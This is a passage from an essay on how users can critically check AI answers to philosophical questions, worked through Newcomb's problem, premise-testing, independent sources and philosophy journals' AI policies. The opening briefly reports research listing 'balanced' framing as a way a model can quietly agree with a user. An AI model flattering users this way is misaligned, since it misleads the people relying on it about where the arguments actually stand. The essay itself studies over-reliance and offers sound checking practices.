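A two-sided answer can still mislead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists "balanced" framing among the ways a model can quietly agree with a user, and lists false balance as a separate fault. A chatbot can argue both sides at equal length whether or not both deserve it. Both sides of Newcomb's problem have serious defenders, but a user with a less familiar question would need another source to find out whether the same is true there.

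### Finding the disputed premise

The user now writes out both arguments as premises and a conclusion, as she would for Lean. Two-boxers accept the one-boxer's figures and reject only the principle that a rational person takes the option with the higher expected value, when that value is calculated from the probability of each state given the choice. The user can find this out by asking the AI which premise a two-boxer would deny, or by comparing the two lists of premises.

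None of the experiments above asked people to break up a philosophical argument in this way, but there is some indirect evidence in favour of doing so. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people checked an AI's data analysis better when they could see its assumptions separately and edit them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people over-rely on AI less when they see reasons it might be wrong than when they see reasons in its favour. A two-boxer's objection to the expected-value principle is a reason of the first kind.

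To test the principle, the user can apply it to Joe's choice of career. It seems to favour becoming an athlete, because that would be a sign that he has not inherited the disease. If she finds that absurd, she has a reason to doubt the principle. A one-boxer can reply that Joe already knows he would like to be an academic, and that this preference is the evidence that he has inherited the disease, which choosing athletics would not weaken. The user then has to ask whether a contestant in Newcomb's problem could also learn her own inclination before she chooses.

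She should also alter the case in the other direction. Suppose she can bind herself to a choice the day before the predictor makes the forecast. Two-boxers would now tell her to commit to one box, because the commitment causes the million to be there. So they do want the million, but think it is too late to influence whether it is there once the predictor has acted. The altered cases don't settle the question, but a user who has worked through them can say what the answer depends on.

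### Consulting a different kind of source

AI systems tend to share errors, so a better check than a second chatbot is something written before chatbots existed, such as Nozick's 1969 paper, or a person who takes both boxes and is willing to argue about it. The user wants to find out whether the AI left out an argument or gave a weak version of one, not to get a deciding vote. If a well-informed person disagrees with the AI, that also meets one of Lange's conditions for withholding deference.

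None of the experiments above tested whether discussing a philosophical question with a friend improves people's philosophical judgement. Such a discussion is most useful when the user keeps the AI out of it. If her friend prepares by asking the same model, she will hear the same selection of arguments twice.

### Recording what has been checked

By this point the user has treated different parts of the AI's answer differently. She can write them down separately.

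| Part of the answer | What she did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One box averages $900,000 and two average $101,000, if the 90% holds for each choice | Redid the arithmetic | Verified |
| The conclusion follows from the premises | Looked for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false | Verified, if she did it competently |
| Philosophers are divided on the problem | Read it in the AI's answer | On trust, but easy to look up |
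| A rational person should count what a choice indicates | Read the case for it and tried it on Joe | Followed |
| Taking one box is correct | Relied on everything above | Followed |

A conclusion can't be better supported than the weakest premise it depends on. Someone who keeps no record of what she checked may later remember that she checked the answer and forget that she checked only the arithmetic.

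People who use AI may need a reminder that they can leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six difficult questions about films and could always decline to answer. When AI advice was available, hardly anyone declined, even though the advice was usually wrong, and people were right less often than those without AI. Paying people for accuracy made them somewhat more willing to decline, but still much less willing than people without AI. The experiments did not test whether keeping a record would help.

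### Asking for something other than a verdict

A user can avoid some of this work by asking an AI for help that is easier to check, such as help finding their way around existing philosophy. Max Noichl proposes this use in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, an essay that won a prize in a 2024 competition organised with the research group AI Impacts. He doubts that systems like those available in 2024 could produce interesting philosophy of their own.

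To show how, he had GPT-4o go through 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. It found 6,059 positions in them, and for each one it recorded whether the author argued for or against it and copied the passage that showed this. Other software then drew a map that placed papers close together if they covered similar subjects and took similar positions. Papers for and against the Chinese room argument, John Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, ended up in neighbouring groups.

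Noichl's main evidence that the map is accurate is that its layout makes sense. He does not report how often human readers would have classified a paper differently. But a reader can compare any entry with the passage it came from. On a map of Newcomb's problem, she could look up the disputed principle, see who rejects it and read their reasons in their own words. She would still have to work out who is right, and the map would include only published objections.

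*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes a similar suggestion by a researcher named Miller, that an AI should give evidence for and against a person's own hypothesis instead of recommending an answer and defending it. This is hard to combine with hiding one's view from the AI, but a user can do both by submitting her hypothesis and a rival one without saying which is hers.

The philosopher Philipp Koralus has proposed a more general aim, which he calls "Autonomy Preserving Intelligence Augmentation". He explained it in an early 2026 lecture that Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI published. He argues that people who use AI gain agency, which he defines as the ability to pursue their ends effectively. They become more productive as they use it for higher levels of their thinking, but eventually their judgements may no longer be their own, which he calls "autocomplete for life". People who refuse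 to use AI keep their autonomy but achieve less.

Koralus takes philosophical conversation as a model for avoiding both losses. When two people look for the truth together, one person's questions may change the other's view, but the view still belongs to the person who holds it. He adds that a sophist can ask the same sequence of questions as a philosopher, so the two differ in whether they are seeking the truth. He suggests that an AI may need some autonomy of its own to seek it.

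This is a sensible goal for people who build AI systems, but it gives users little guidance, because they see the questions and not the aim behind them. Users can still protect themselves in ways that work whatever the aim is, such as writing down their view before the conversation and reading an opposing view afterwards.

### Sharing the work of checking

Few people will go through all seven steps for every question, but a reading group could divide them. One person could check whether an argument is valid, another could compare its claims about the literature with the originals, and a third could look for altered cases. Hardwig's physicists share their work in a similar way. Dividing the work succeeds only if each person honestly reports what they checked.

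Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of an AI's arguments on some subject are sound, and that a careful reader accepts all the sound ones and half of the unsound ones. If five people check an argument independently and all accept it, it is 97% likely to be sound. If they pass it on without checking it, it is still only 50% likely to be sound. Someone who receives the argument from all five cannot tell whether they checked it unless they say so. She may then pass it on too, and the next reader will count six people who seem to vouch for it.

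Philosophy journals have started to set rules about this. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) quotes the policy of *Ethics*, a leading journal in moral and political philosophy:

- An AI cannot be an author or co-author, because authors must take moral and legal responsibility for their assertions, arguments and sources.
- Authors must disclose which AI tools they used to generate content and how. Presenting an AI's list of objections as one's own counts as plagiarism.
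- Authors may need to trace an AI's example or objection to the person who first published it.
- Reviewers must base their assessment on their own reading of the paper, and not even partly on an AI's summary.

The rule for reviewers protects the independence of their checks. If two reviewers relied on summaries from the same model, they could both miss an argument the model left out. The disclosure rule gives readers some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel thinks they need about who did the thinking. But the principles that the journal's editor, Douglas Portmore, listed in the comments concern credit, confidentiality and independent reviewing, so an author could properly acknowledge an AI's objection without having checked whether it was any good.

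Martin Peterson raised a harder case in the comments. An AI confirms that an argument is valid, the argument is too complex for any human to grasp in full, and the philosopher lists the AI as a co-author. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish the paper. The philosopher could remove the AI's name, but would then be taking responsibility for a step that no human had followed. A proof assistant could check that step because it concerns only validity, but it could not check an AI's judgment that a premise is plausible.

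Other publishers are stricter. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI did not contribute to the content, style or citations of their manuscripts. The University of Chicago Press' *AI Guidelines* forbid book authors to use AI to write text or generate arguments, but let journals make their own rules. *Artificial intelligence policies in bioethics and health humanities* surveyed 50 journals and found that many had no clear rules. Only eight had a clear policy of their own, and five explicitly banned AI-generated text.

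A ban keeps out unchecked AI text only if authors obey it, and one commenter on Daily Nous asked how *Ethics* would detect those who don't. Disclosure rules have the same weakness, but they let honest authors say which parts they checked.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Sometimes people have to act before they can finish checking. A contestant in Newcomb's problem who has five minutes left can start with what she would lose by being wrong. If she takes one box and the two-boxers are right, she gives up $1,000. If she takes both boxes and the one-boxers are right, she gives up $799,000 on average. If she weighs these losses by how likely each side is to be right, she should take one box unless she is more than about 99.9% sure of the two-boxers' view.

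The AI's verdict therefore does not help her. If she started at even odds and an AI that is right 90% of the time recommended taking two boxes, she would be 90% sure of the two-boxers' view, which is not enough to change her decision.

The verdict would matter if the opaque box held at most $1,500 instead of $1 million. One box would then yield $1,350 on average and two would yield $1,150, so she would risk $1,000 by taking one box and only $200 by taking both. At even odds she should take both. If the same AI recommended one box, she should take one. (Someone could object that a rational person follows the correct principle and does not hedge between principles. That objection is itself hard to settle in five minutes.)

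Governments may face similar choices with much more at stake. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of decisions that depend on whether AI systems are conscious or have rights. He hopes AI can help people understand such issues before they have to decide, but also wants them to consider which kinds of thinking they should not delegate.

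Bentham's Bulldog argues for handing important decisions to AIs that are better at philosophy than people are. He thinks such AIs would probably get closer to the right answers than people would, even if they didn't reach them. People make predictable mistakes, such as neglecting the size of a problem because they can't picture it, and somebody has to make the decisions. This argument is good if the alternative is a hurried human decision, but weaker if people could wait and decide later with better advice.

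Some of his claims support waiting. He expects AIs that merely surpass the best human philosophers to miss most of the value the future could have, because securing it requires correct answers to several very hard questions. A permanent decision based on their advice could therefore lose much of that value. He also expects AI to make progress in philosophy quickly, since philosophy needs no physical experiments. If so, a short delay might bring much better advice.

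How long people should wait before acting on an AI's moral conclusion depends partly on whether they could correct a mistake. Suppose a policy does 100 units of good if the conclusion behind it is right and 100 units of harm if it is wrong. Suppose also that today's AI is right 70% of the time and that waiting would raise this to 90%. If the decision is permanent, acting now does 40 units of good on average and acting later does 80, so people should wait if the delay itself does less than 40 units of harm. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that people would soon notice a mistake and switch to the right policy. Acting now then does 88 units of good on average and acting later does 96, so they should wait only if the delay does less than 8 units of harm.

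Reversibility can also favour one option over another. A government that wrongly bans fish farming can lift the ban next year, though farmers will have lost money, but it can't undo the harm to the fish if it wrongly allows farming. So it could reasonably impose a temporary ban without believing the AI's conclusion that fish farming is wrong, as long as the conclusion is likely enough and the harm would be great enough.

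Delay is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Philosophers have had more than fifty years to think about Newcomb's problem, and another year of the same discussion would probably not help a government much, but a year spent testing an AI's reasoning or looking for neglected objections might help.

The chance of later correction may be smaller in philosophy than the calculation assumes, because a policy based on a false moral conclusion can appear to work well, whereas a bad economic policy tends to do visible damage. People have to find the moral mistake by argument alone, which is less likely if everyone has left that kind of thinking to the AI that made it. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's post predicted the opposite problem, that a superintelligent AI would deny that there are objective moral truths and that philosophers like Bentham's Bulldog would refuse to accept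 this. A government that has to act on an AI's moral conclusion could guard against both dangers by stating in advance which premise it is taking on trust and what would make it change course, and by funding people who reject the conclusion to keep looking for errors.
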